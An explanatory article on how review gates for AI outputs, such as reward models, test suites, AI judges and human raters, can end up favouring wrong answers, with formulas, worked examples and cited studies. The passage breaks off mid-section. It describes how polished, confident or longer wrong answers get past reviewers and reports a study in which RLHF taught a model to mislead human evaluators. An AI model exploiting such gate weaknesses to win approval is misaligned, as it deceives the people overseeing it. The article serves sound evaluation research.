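# When review gates for AI outputs favor the worse outputs

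## What a review gate is and what it means for one to be inverted

A review gate is a person, program or model whose verdict determines whether a user sees an AI output, whether that output is chosen over other candidates, or whether the model that produced it is rewarded. Language models write fluently even when the content is wrong, so developers use gates to check their answers before they are used.

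All practical gates make mistakes, and many accept a large share of wrong outputs. Such a gate can still be useful if it accepts an even larger share of correct ones. An inverted gate has the more serious fault of accepting a larger share of wrong outputs than of correct ones, so the outputs it accepts are worse on average than the full set it reviewed. One suspected cause is polish, meaning features such as length, formatting, fluency and a confident tone, which make an output look good without making it correct.

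### Kinds of gate and their uses

Human raters read an output and approve it, reject it or rank it against others, often with only a few minutes for each. Verifiers check correctness automatically. Unit tests run a program on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, a proof checker checks each step of a formal proof, and a language model acting as a judge reads an answer and returns a verdict. Reward models, which are trained on human preferences, give each output a numerical score.

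In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one language model defends an answer with three to five checkable sub-claims, and another model challenges them. The system reports the answer with high confidence only if the challenger accepts it and the defender never changed it. Other answers can go to a stronger model or a person.

Gates also choose among candidates. In best-of-N sampling, a model produces N answers to the same question, and the system submits one that the gate accepts or the one it scores highest. How much the extra samples help depends heavily on the gate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a set of math problems where repeated sampling from a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eventually produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems. Picking the most frequent answer solved only about 43% of the problems.

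The remaining use is training, where the gate's verdict becomes the reward. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output a score r and predicts that a person will prefer output a to output b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)), so only the difference in scores matters. In the last stage, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers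 in place of the contractors, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses separate symbols for three things that are easy to confuse in this arrangement: whether the output is correct, whether a human evaluator with limited time approves it, and what score the training proxy assigns. The proxy learns from human verdicts and can inherit their weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places RLHF within a longer sequence of post-training steps that now includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an answer check or a test suite supplies the reward directly. Reward models and verifiers therefore both serve as training gates in current practice.

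### The basic quantities

Suppose that someone knows which outputs are correct. Four numbers then describe a gate that accepts or rejects:

- the base rate p, the share of outputs that are correct before any filtering;
- the true-accept rate T, the share of correct outputs that the gate accepts;
- the false-accept rate F, the share of wrong outputs that the gate accepts;
- the overall acceptance rate A, which equals pT + (1 − p)F.

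Discrimination (J) is T − F. Statisticians call it Youden's index and use it to evaluate diagnostic tests. It runs from −1 to 1. A perfect gate scores 1, and a gate that accepts at random, or accepts everything, scores 0. A gate with J below zero is inverted. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends J, or a rescaled version of it, for evaluating both AI judges and human annotators, mainly because J doesn't change with the mix of correct and wrong outputs. T is calculated only from correct outputs and F only from wrong ones. Plain accuracy does depend on the mix, so a gate that accepts everything is 95% accurate when 95% of outputs are correct.

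J does not depend on the base rate, but it can vary with the model whose outputs the gate reviews. Wrong answers from a strong model can be harder to catch than wrong answers from a weak one. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using its original tests as the gate and a much larger test suite as the ground truth. The false-accept rate ranged from 1.5% for programs by Vicuna-7B to 31% for those by GPT-4o. J therefore needs to be measured again for each new model.

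Whether filtering helps follows from one line of algebra. The accuracy of the accepted pool is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F), which exceeds p exactly when T > pT + (1 − p)F, that is, when T > F.

The condition does not depend on the base rate. A gate improves any mixed pool, however slightly, if T is greater than F, and makes it worse if T is less than F.

Many studies report neither T nor F. They give the accuracy gap, which is accuracy among accepted outputs minus accuracy among the rest. Accuracy among the accepted is pT/A, and among the rest it is p(1 − T)/(1 − A). Subtracting and putting both over a common denominator gives p(T − A)/(A(1 − A)). Since T − A = (1 − p)(T − F), the result is

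accuracy gap = p(1 − p)J / (A(1 − A)).

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive whenever the pool is mixed and the gate accepts some outputs and rejects others. The accuracy gap and J therefore always have the same sign, so a negative gap indicates inversion just as reliably as a negative J. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, derives the same relation differently, calling the gap markedness and J informedness. Both have the same numerator, the surplus of correct acceptances over what chance would produce.

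### A worked example

Take 1,000 invented outputs, of which 600 are correct, and send them through two gates.

| | Weak gate: accepts | Weak gate: rejects | Inverted gate: accepts | Inverted gate: rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (600) | 480 | 120 | 420 | 180 |
| Wrong (400) | 280 | 120 | 320 | 80 |
| All (1,000) | 760 | 240 | 740 | 260 |

The weak gate has T = 0.80 and F = 0.70, so J = 0.10. It accepts 760 outputs, of which 480 (63.2%) are correct, compared with 50% of the outputs it rejects. The identity gives the same 13.2-point gap: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.10 / (0.76 × 0.24) = 0.132. The gate accepts 70% of the errors but still raises accuracy from 60% to 63.2%.

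For the inverted gate, T is 0.70 and F is 0.80, so J = −0.10. Accuracy is 420/740, or 56.8%, among the outputs it accepted and 69.2% among those it rejected, a gap of −12.5 points. Skipping the gate would have given better accuracy than relying on it, and keeping only the rejected outputs would have given better accuracy still. Collot and colleagues note that reversing the verdicts would correct this kind of classifier. Only someone who already knows that the gate is inverted, and expects it to stay that way, can use this remedy.

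A gate can be inverted even if it lets few errors through. Suppose a very strict gate accepts 30 of the 600 correct outputs and 40 of the 400 wrong ones. It stops 90% of errors, but only 43% of the outputs it accepts are correct, compared with 60% before review.

The base rate affects the size of the gap but not its sign. If the inverted gate kept its T and F but only 5% of outputs were correct, accuracy would be 4.4% among accepted outputs and 7.3% among the rest, a gap of about −3 points instead of −12.5. Comparing gaps from benchmarks of different difficulty is therefore a poor way to tell which gate is worse.

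Best-of-N sampling makes the stakes plainer. For a single question, and a system that submits a random pick from the accepted candidates, Iyengar proves that the chance of submitting a correct answer is

(pT/A) × (1 − (1 − A)^N).

As N grows, the bracket approaches 1 and success levels off at pT/A, the accuracy of the accepted pool. On a question that the model gets right 60% of the time, success can reach at most 63.2% with the weak gate and 56.8% with the inverted gate. However many samples are drawn, the inverted gate therefore gives a lower success rate than the 60% from a single unfiltered answer.

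In the model of training that *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes, the sign of J determines how the trained model's share of wrong answers changes. The share shrinks when J is positive, drifts when J is zero, and grows until wrong answers take over when J is negative.

### Gates that compare or score

In some gates, a rater picks the better of two answers instead of accepting or rejecting a single one. The rater's pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs with one correct and one wrong answer in which the rater picks the correct one. Guessing gives 50%, so an accuracy reliably below 50% is the counterpart of a negative J.

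The usual measure for gates that assign scores is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. When AUROC is below 0.5, wrong answers tend to score higher. Powers shows that AUROC equals (J + 1)/2 for a gate with a single yes-or-no threshold, so for such a gate AUROC is below 0.5 exactly when J is negative.

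A gate with many possible thresholds can have an AUROC below 0.5 and still have a positive J at some of them. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) used several public reward models to score Llama-3.1-8B's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. One reward model, URM, had an AUROC of 0.43, so its ranking was inverted over the whole range. But at a strict threshold, meant to admit about 5% of wrong answers, it accepted 8.8% of the correct answers and 4.9% of the wrong ones, which gives a positive J. The reverse can also happen. If a system submits only the top-scoring of N candidates, its results depend more on the accuracy of the very highest scores as N grows, and a respectable AUROC does not guarantee that accuracy.

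AUROC also depends on which answers are compared. When it is pooled over many questions, a gate can raise it by scoring answers to easy questions higher than answers to hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question. In Iyengar's data on software-repair agents, an AI verifier's AUROC was 0.79 when pooled and 0.75 within single tasks. That difference is small, but if a gate's pooled AUROC is just above 0.5, the entire margin above 0.5 could come from differences in question difficulty.

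### Leniency, full inversion and conditional inversion

Lenient gates, which have a high false-accept rate but a still higher T, are easy to find. Iyengar reports that AI judges, drawn at random from a panel of eight, accepted 50.7% of wrong answers to MATH-500 and 93.1% of correct ones, so J was about 0.42 and the filter was still useful. Test suites are often lenient too. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared the test suite of MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, with an extended suite of about 105 tests per task. During one set of training runs, the short suite rewarded 2,821 programs that the long one rejected, and an audit found that roughly 48% of these were wrong. The short suite's J still stayed positive, because a few simple tests miss many bugs but seldom fail a correct program.

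Full inversion means that F exceeds T over everything the gate reviews. A possible example is the deliberation system described above, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended answers and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged them on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions. Sedoc and colleagues found that 15.2% of accepted answers were correct, 7.1 points below the rest. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) later split the acceptances by truth and reported that the challenger accepted 32.1% of false initial answers and 25.0% of true ones. This difference is also 7.1 points, but only by coincidence, since it compares acceptance rates, while the earlier figure compares accuracies and counts answers that the defender revised along the way. The interval around the difference in acceptance rates includes zero, so the result suggests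 inversion but doesn't establish it. On the same benchmark, a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted 73.5% of true answers and 36.9% of false ones, which is lenient but clearly not inverted.

Conditional inversion is inversion within one class of cases, such as very hard questions or pairs in which the wrong answer has the better formatting. A good overall figure can hide it. The stronger pair had an accuracy gap of +27.9 points over 513 questions, but −24.3 points on the 25 engineering questions, where 5 of the 16 accepted answers were correct, as were 5 of the 9 others. With so few questions, and with engineering only one of eight subject groups, chance could easily have produced one reversal of this size. In Bae's data, a reward model from the Qwen family had an AUROC of 0.59 over GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 0.44 on the questions that the answering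 model got right less than a fifth of the time.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

It is possible to prove that inversion, or some consequence of it, follows from stated assumptions, but real gates may not meet those assumptions. Rad and colleagues backed their analysis with training runs on Python tasks, but they produced the negative J themselves by corrupting the rewards. Their runs therefore give evidence about what an inverted gate does to a model, but don't show how often inverted gates occur.

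Controlled experiments with people can isolate a cause because the experimenter decides who sees a polished version of an answer and who sees a plain one, but the findings are shown only for the readers, materials and time limits tested. Matched-pair tests similarly examine reward models and AI judges by pairing a correct answer with a wrong one that differs in a chosen respect, such as length or tone. A pairwise accuracy below 50% demonstrates conditional inversion. It doesn't estimate how a gate performs overall, because the tester picked the pairs and they may be rare in ordinary use.

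Tests on naturally produced answers measure a gate's overall performance. They give T and F for the mix of outputs that a particular model generates, so they can show directly whether the gate is fully inverted, but they seldom show why it prefers the answers it does.

Training experiments show how a gate's performance changes as a model is trained. Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions before and after RLHF. In one of their set-ups, the false-accept rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, while the answers' correctness barely changed. This shows that optimizing a model against a proxy for human approval can make its errors harder for people to catch. To conclude that the human gate had become inverted, we would also need the true-accept rate after training.

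Observing gates in use shows how real reviewers act when their decisions have real consequences. The weak point is usually the rejected outputs. If nobody checks whether they were correct, researchers can't compute J or the accuracy gap, and a long list of accepted errors is evidence only that the gate is lenient.

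## Theory: how a gate can come to select errors

A gate can respond to correctness and still favor wrong outputs if it also rewards polish and wrong outputs are more polished, or if it is most lenient on the questions the model usually gets wrong. Drawing many candidates, submitting the highest-scoring output or polling several judges can each magnify a weakness that would do little harm in a single verdict.

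### Polish

Suppose that a gate gives each output the score

c + b × x,

where c is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong, x is its polish, and b is the weight that the gate puts on polish. The gate accepts every output that scores above some threshold. If wrong outputs have on average Δ more polish than correct ones, their mean score overtakes that of correct outputs when

Δ > 1/b.

When polish is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, this is also the exact condition for F to exceed T at every threshold, because one group's scores are a shifted copy of the other's.

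With b = 0.5, the gate favors wrong outputs only if they are more than two standard deviations more polished than correct ones, which is an enormous difference. With b = 2, the difference only has to exceed half a standard deviation. For example, if b = 2, Δ = 0.8 standard deviations and the average polish of correct outputs is zero, correct outputs score 1 on average and wrong ones 1.6. A threshold halfway between, at 1.3, accepts 44% of the correct outputs and 56% of the wrong ones, so J is −0.12. If Δ were 0.2, a halfway threshold would accept 56% of the correct outputs and 44% of the wrong ones.

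A heavy weight on polish cannot invert this gate by itself. If correct and wrong outputs are equally polished, raising b only adds noise, and J shrinks toward zero without crossing it. A case for inversion therefore needs evidence that wrong answers are longer or more confident, as well as evidence that the gate favors long or confident answers.

The model also gives a reason to expect conditional inversion on very hard questions. Suppose the gate can barely detect correctness on them, so that a correct output earns w points instead of 1. The gate then inverts when Δ > w/b. With b = 0.5, reducing w from 1 to 0.1 lowers this threshold from 2 standard deviations to 0.2.

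Polished errors among the accepted outputs are weak evidence of inversion, though. Suppose correct and wrong outputs are equally polished, with b = 2 and a threshold of 0.5. The gate then favors correct outputs, accepting 60% of them and 40% of wrong ones. But a wrong output needs more polish to be accepted, so accepted errors average 0.96 standard deviations above the mean in polish, compared with 0.65 for accepted correct outputs. Someone reading the accepted outputs would notice that the errors were more polished and might wrongly conclude that the gate preferred errors.

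Whether wrong outputs are more polished depends on the task and the model. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked models to follow style rules, such as a naming convention or a maximum line length, while solving HumanEval problems. Among programs that passed the benchmark's basic tests, those that failed a more thorough suite broke the style rules more often than those that passed it, for every model and every rule. In that setting, the correct programs were more polished. Training a model against a gate could change this, since the gate rewards polish whether or not the answer is right.

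The result depends on the linear score and the equal spreads. If scores vary more among wrong outputs than among correct ones, the sign of J can depend on the threshold, which matters a great deal for top-score selection.

### Mixed difficulty

A gate can be inverted over a whole set of questions without being inverted on any part of it. Imagine 100 answers to familiar questions and 100 to unfamiliar ones:

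| Questions | Correct answers | Gate accepts | Wrong answers | Gate accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50 | 15 (30%) | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| Unfamiliar | 10 | 6 (60%) | 90 | 54 (60%) |
| All | 60 | 21 (35%) | 140 | 59 (42%) |

On familiar questions, the gate accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones (J = 0.20). On unfamiliar questions, it accepts both at the same rate (J = 0). Over all 200 answers, though, the true-accept rate is 35% and the false-accept rate is 42%, so only 26% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 30% before filtering.

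This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups reverses in the pooled data. Most of the correct answers (50 of 60) come from familiar questions, where the gate is strict, while most of the wrong ones (90 of 140) come from unfamiliar questions, where it is lenient. The effect can outweigh real skill at telling correct answers from wrong ones. If the gate accepted all ten correct answers to unfamiliar questions, J would be positive in both groups, at 0.20 and 0.40, but the overall true-accept rate would be 41.7%, still slightly below the false-accept rate of 42.1%.

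The harm depends on what the gate is used for. A gate that decides which answers users see gives them a worse selection than they would get without it. A gate that only chooses among several answers to the same question helps on familiar questions and does no harm on unfamiliar ones.

The key assumption is that the gate is more lenient where the model is weaker. That is plausible for a reviewer who can't check unfamiliar material and gives it the benefit of the doubt, but the available measurements of automated verifiers mostly show the opposite. In Iyengar's data on software-repair agents, the verifier's average score for a task had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of attempts that succeeded, so it was more lenient on easy tasks. *Variation in Verification* (2025) similarly reports that true-accept rates rose as problems became easier, for every combination of generator and verifier.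 When a gate is more lenient on easier questions, pooling questions of different difficulty makes it look better than it is within a single question. Mixed difficulty can therefore bias a measurement in either direction, and only a breakdown by difficulty shows which direction it is.

### Repeated sampling

In Iyengar's notation, the earlier formula for submitting a random pick from the accepted candidates reads

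S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Here s is the overall acceptance rate (written A before), and a = pT is the probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted.

The proof gives each candidate a random arrival time between 0 and 1 and submits the accepted candidate that arrives first, which is equivalent to picking one of the accepted candidates at random. A candidate arriving at time u succeeds if it is correct and accepted, which has probability a, and if none of the other N − 1 candidates has been accepted by then, which has probability (1 − su)^(N − 1). Integrating over u and summing over the N candidates gives the formula.

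The ceiling a/s lies below the base rate p whenever F exceeds T. For the inverted gate in the earlier worked example, success is 42% with one sample, 53% with two and 56.5% with four, just short of the 56.8% ceiling. A developer who plotted only this curve would see that more samples help, but not that a single unfiltered answer is right 60% of the time.

The harm from a gate's false accepts can also be hard to notice when the sampling budget is small. Iyengar proves that false accepts lower the gate's success rate by at most N × F. If F is 1%, the loss is at most 4 percentage points with four samples, but the bound allows a far larger loss with a hundred. These results assume that candidates are independent once the question is fixed. Models often produce near-duplicate answers, which breaks the assumption, especially when N is large.

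#### Why late passes are more often wrong

An answer that passes only after many failures is more likely to be a false accept than one that passes on the first try, even if the gate's error rates stay constant. Each failure is evidence that the question is hard for the model, and on hard questions most of the answers submitted to the gate are wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this using values from Llama 3.1 8B's performance on HumanEval. 58% of tasks are easy, and the language model solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. These values imply that 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong. The share rises to 42% among programs that first pass on the second attempt and 58% on the third, and it approaches 63% with further attempts.

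The gate in this example is good, with J = 0.75 throughout. Even on the hard tasks, where 63% of passing programs are wrong, the filter raises accuracy from 13% to 37%. A high error rate among late passes is therefore a reason to limit the number of attempts, but it doesn't show whether the gate is inverted. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that submitting a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if computing were free.

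Mathematics shows the same trend. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted one. Human experts then re-checked a random sample of the accepted responses:

| Evaluator | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28% false | 35% false | 49% false |
| DS-R1-Qwen-32B as judge | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
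| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

Both AI judges detected the trend, but DS-R1-Qwen-32B found only about half as many false accepts as the experts did, and Qwen2.5-72B found about a quarter as many. A developer who used either judge to audit the verifier would have badly underestimated its false accepts.

Rao and colleagues also prove that the expected share of false accepts rises with N when exactly one of N attempts passes. The proof assumes that the gate accepts every correct answer, that its false-accept rate is the same for all problems, and that every level of model accuracy is equally likely before any attempts. A simpler estimate treats the observed pass rate, 1/N, as the true one. If the gate accepts 10% of wrong answers, the estimated share of false accepts is 11% at N = 2, 33% at N = 4 and 78% at N = 8. The experts' figures rose much more slowly, and they may partly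 reflect a verifier that makes more mistakes on harder problems, which the proof's assumptions exclude. Because the experts re-checked only accepted responses, their results can't be used to calculate T or F.

Another experiment in the same paper tested repeated sampling with a gate that really was inverted. The researchers replaced the reference answer with "0" for 20% of problems, so the verifier generally rejected correct answers to those problems and accepted "0". Extra sampling made Llama-3.1-8B much more likely to produce this wrong answer at least once. It produced a response matching the false reference in 4.3% of cases with two samples per problem and in 28.1% with 16.

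### Top-score selection

A system that submits whichever candidate scores highest can fail badly even when its gate has a respectable AUROC, as an invented example shows.

Suppose correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A correct answer outscores a wrong one 67% of the time, so AUROC is 0.67. A threshold of 0.5 works well, accepting 69% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. At a threshold of 2, the gate accepts 16% of each. Above that, it accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones. A threshold of 4 accepts about 0.13% of correct answers and 2.3% of wrong ones, a rate roughly 17 times as high. Wrong answers score lower on average, but their scores vary so much more that they supply nearly all of the highest ones.

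If half of the candidates are correct, the top-scoring one is correct about 59% of the time with two candidates and 58% with four, but about 40% with 16 and 11% with 100. In a test with only a few candidates, the gate would have appeared to help.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out the general theory. For any single question, the accuracy of top-score selection depends only on the base rate and the ROC curve, which plots T against F as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. With two candidates, AUROC is all that matters, and accuracy is p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC. With very many candidates, what matters is the slope m of the curve at its strict end, where T and F both start from zero. Accuracy then approaches

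pm / (pm + 1 − p).

This limit is below the base rate exactly when m is less than 1, which means the gate is inverted at its strictest thresholds. In the example above, m is zero, so accuracy eventually falls to zero.

Generating more candidates can reduce accuracy only if the ROC curve is non-concave, meaning that somewhere along it, answers with higher scores are less likely to be correct than answers with lower scores. Changing the selection rule to keep sampling until an answer clears a very strict threshold does not avoid the problem, because accuracy approaches the same limit.

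Dorner and colleagues also prove that a gate's accuracy with few samples does not determine its accuracy with many. For any gate whose limiting accuracy is below 100%, there are other gates that perform almost identically up to a chosen number of samples and then approach either 0% or 100%. Their experiments with Qwen and Llama models showed a milder form of this. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, two verifiers of different sizes gave the same accuracy with few samples but diverged as the number grew. One small Llama verifier had a partly non-concave curve on a question they examined, but none of these results was a collapse like the one in the invented example.

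That example depends on the highest scores of wrong answers exceeding those of correct ones, which a wide spread alone does not guarantee. *UniScale* (2026) analyzed about 106,000 samples and found that the verifier's scores for wrong answers were scattered but not systematically high. AUROC was 0.81, and the scores remained useful for choosing answers. The example also assumes that scores follow a normal curve, which real scores may not. When Iyengar used normal-shaped tails to forecast top-score selection on software-repair tasks, the forecast for 16 attempts was about 7 points too low.

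Measured results for top-score selection are mixed. On those software-repair tasks, Iyengar found that when there were at least two attempts, submitting the top-scoring one beat every fixed threshold he tried. He also tested Weaver, a method that combines many weak verifiers into one score. Picking the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by AI judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, less than the 46–49% from a single judge call. Neither Weaver result shows inversion.

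### Shared mistakes

A majority vote among several judges can cancel out their individual errors only if the errors differ. When many judges make the same mistake, the vote makes a likely false accept nearly certain.

Let T_k and F_k be the true-accept and false-accept rates of a majority of k judges, with k odd. Iyengar proves that, for a given question and with many candidates, k judges lower the accuracy of the accepted pool relative to one judge exactly when

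F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1.

The accuracy of accepted outputs equals 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × F/T), where p is the share of all outputs that are correct, F is the false-accept rate and T is the true-accept rate. For a fixed p, accuracy depends only on the ratio F/T. Voting therefore lowers accuracy when it multiplies F by a larger factor than T, but a rise in F does no harm if T rises by at least the same factor.

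In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of answers are correct. Each judge has a 75% chance of accepting the more deceptive 60% of wrong answers and a 5% chance of accepting the others. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a very large panel accepts 60%. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers, voting leaves T at 90%, and the accuracy of accepted answers falls from 56% to 50%. If instead each judge has a 60% chance of accepting any given correct answer, the panel raises T from 60% to nearly 100%, and accuracy rises from 46% to 53%, even though F increases by the same amount.

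In the harmful case, the panel is worse than one judge but still not inverted. Voting can also produce full inversion if correct answers tend to fall just short of a majority. Suppose each judge has a 45% chance of accepting any correct answer. Of the wrong answers, 40% are highly deceptive, and each judge accepts these 90% of the time. Each judge accepts the other 60% only 5% of the time.

| Number of judges | True-accept rate | False-accept rate | J |
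|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 39.0% | +0.06 |
| 3 | 42.5% | 39.3% | +0.03 |
| 9 | 37.9% | 40.0% | −0.02 |
| Very many | 0% | 40.0% | −0.40 |

A single judge is slightly useful, but nine judges together are slightly harmful. This might happen when correct answers use an unfamiliar method and wrong answers repeat a common misconception.

Real judges do share mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Replacing one randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine calls raised the false-accept rate from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052, and the true-accept rate from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026. The condition for harm therefore held for the pooled rates and on 61% of individual questions.

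The practical damage was negligible. Averaged over questions, the accuracy ceiling stayed at about 72%, and measured success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. Eight extra calls per answer wasted money, but the judges still accepted far more correct answers than wrong ones.

Voting was worthwhile only on GPQA, the benchmark of graduate-level science, where one might have expected judges to be most easily misled. Voting over nine calls cut the false-accept rate by a quarter, raised the true-accept rate by 7%, and improved the ceiling on 86% of questions. Success increased by 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

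Here too, averages over questions can mislead. A forecast based on pooled acceptance rates had the right direction on GPQA, but its predicted gains of 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points were more than twice the real ones, because pooling left out how the judges' error rates varied with question difficulty. When Iyengar kept each question's answers and acceptance rates together, the forecasts were within 0.2 points.

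### Stronger models and fixed tests

A gate can also become worse at telling good outputs from bad ones without changing, because the model it checks improves. Unit tests are the clearest case. Wrong programs from a weak model often fail in obvious ways, but those from a strong model may fail only on unusual inputs. Stroebl and colleagues describe a task that asks for the positive numbers in a list. One program also rounded decimals down to whole numbers, but passed because the basic tests contained only whole numbers.

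Their 2024 study is an important early source, but it is easy to misread. It measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, which was higher for weaker models. Iyengar's 2026 replication used the same data to measure the false-accept rate, the share of wrong programs that passed. That rate rose with model ability, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP. The ordering was the same for three models on CodeContests, a set of competitive-programming problems.

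Both findings can be true because strong models write fewer wrong programs. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and has the lowest HumanEval false-accept rate given earlier, 1.5%, then 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and has the highest rate, 31%, then only 3% of its passing programs are wrong, although its wrong programs are about 20 times as likely to pass. Both calculations assume that the tests pass every correct program.

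For gates that give scores, part of this effect comes from the choice of threshold. Iyengar compared 19 reward models on MATH-500 answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of them accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. When he set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the number fell to 9 of 19, which is what chance would give. The larger model's answers had scored higher in general, whether right or wrong. The same adjustment can't be made to a pass-or-fail test suite, because it has no threshold.

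A test suite that passes every correct program can't favor wrong ones, however high its false-accept rate F rises, because F can't exceed 100%. Stroebl and colleagues met this condition by excluding tasks where correct programs failed the basic tests. Language models used as verifiers reject some correct answers, so they can accept wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones. *Variation in Verification* found that, in one set of tests on reasoning problems in ordinary language, a weak and a strong verifier each accepted more than half of the strongest generator's wrong answers. The strong verifier accepted more of them than the weak one, and was slightly better overall only because it also accepted more of the correct answers.

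## Controlled experiments with human reviewers

In controlled experiments on human reviewers, researchers have varied the tone, length or supposed author of outputs they already knew to be correct or wrong. Reviewers accepted many wrong outputs, and a confident tone or a longer explanation often made them more trusting. But none of the experiments whose published figures allow the comparison establishes that reviewers accepted a larger share of wrong outputs than of correct ones.

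### Tone, length and explanations: results from 2023 and 2024

The early experiments used models such as GPT-3.5, so their model error rates are out of date, though their findings about readers may be less so.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied tone. They instructed several language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid the instruction from the crowdworkers who judged the answers. The crowdworkers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked for errors, and their instructions told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked about 60 answers in each style themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups marked these shares of answers as factually wrong:

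| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Assertive answers contained more errors than cautious ones, yet crowdworkers reported fewer errors in them. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Both conditions of the polish theory were therefore met, since wrong answers were more often assertive and reviewers trusted assertive answers more.

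These figures also limit J. Even if every assertive answer the crowdworkers flagged was wrong, they would have caught only 2.2 of every 24.6 errors, so F was at least 91%. They flagged so few answers of any kind that T was at least 97%. J for assertive answers was therefore between −0.03 and +0.09. The crowdworkers were extremely lenient with these answers, which left little room for inversion.

Tone alone could still make such a gate favor the worse answers. If the crowdworkers' flags were unrelated to accuracy within each style, T would be 95.2% and F 96.1% in an equal mix of cautious and assertive answers, an inversion of about one point. A little skill at spotting errors would cancel it. Complex language, by contrast, was if anything a weak sign of correctness. The researchers found errors in 18.6% of answers written in technical language and 25.0% of those written in simple words.

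*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how the length of an explanation affects people's trust in an answer. Its 301 participants, US residents paid about $12 an hour, each read 40 answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each was right. In one experiment, some answers came with a long explanation, typically of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and others with only a short statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Long explanations raised people's confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which raises T and F together. They did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test moderately favored no difference.

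On the exam questions, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. The model was right on 39% of the answers they rejected, compared with about 50% overall, which implies that T was about 86%, F about 78% and J about 0.08. Rejecting answers therefore made the remaining set slightly more accurate. But the participants' replacements were right only 33% of the time, so replacing the rejected answers lowered accuracy.

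Tone can also carry useful information. Steyvers and colleagues had the models express low, medium or high confidence, and people's trust closely followed the wording. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability of being right, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A confident tone misleads when it is unrelated to accuracy or more common in wrong answers.

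#### Convincing explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true or false. Each judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool readers. The workers had no time limit and were paid at least $14 an hour. Each group of 16 saw different evidence. One group read ChatGPT's explanations, which included its own verdict on each claim, and those verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

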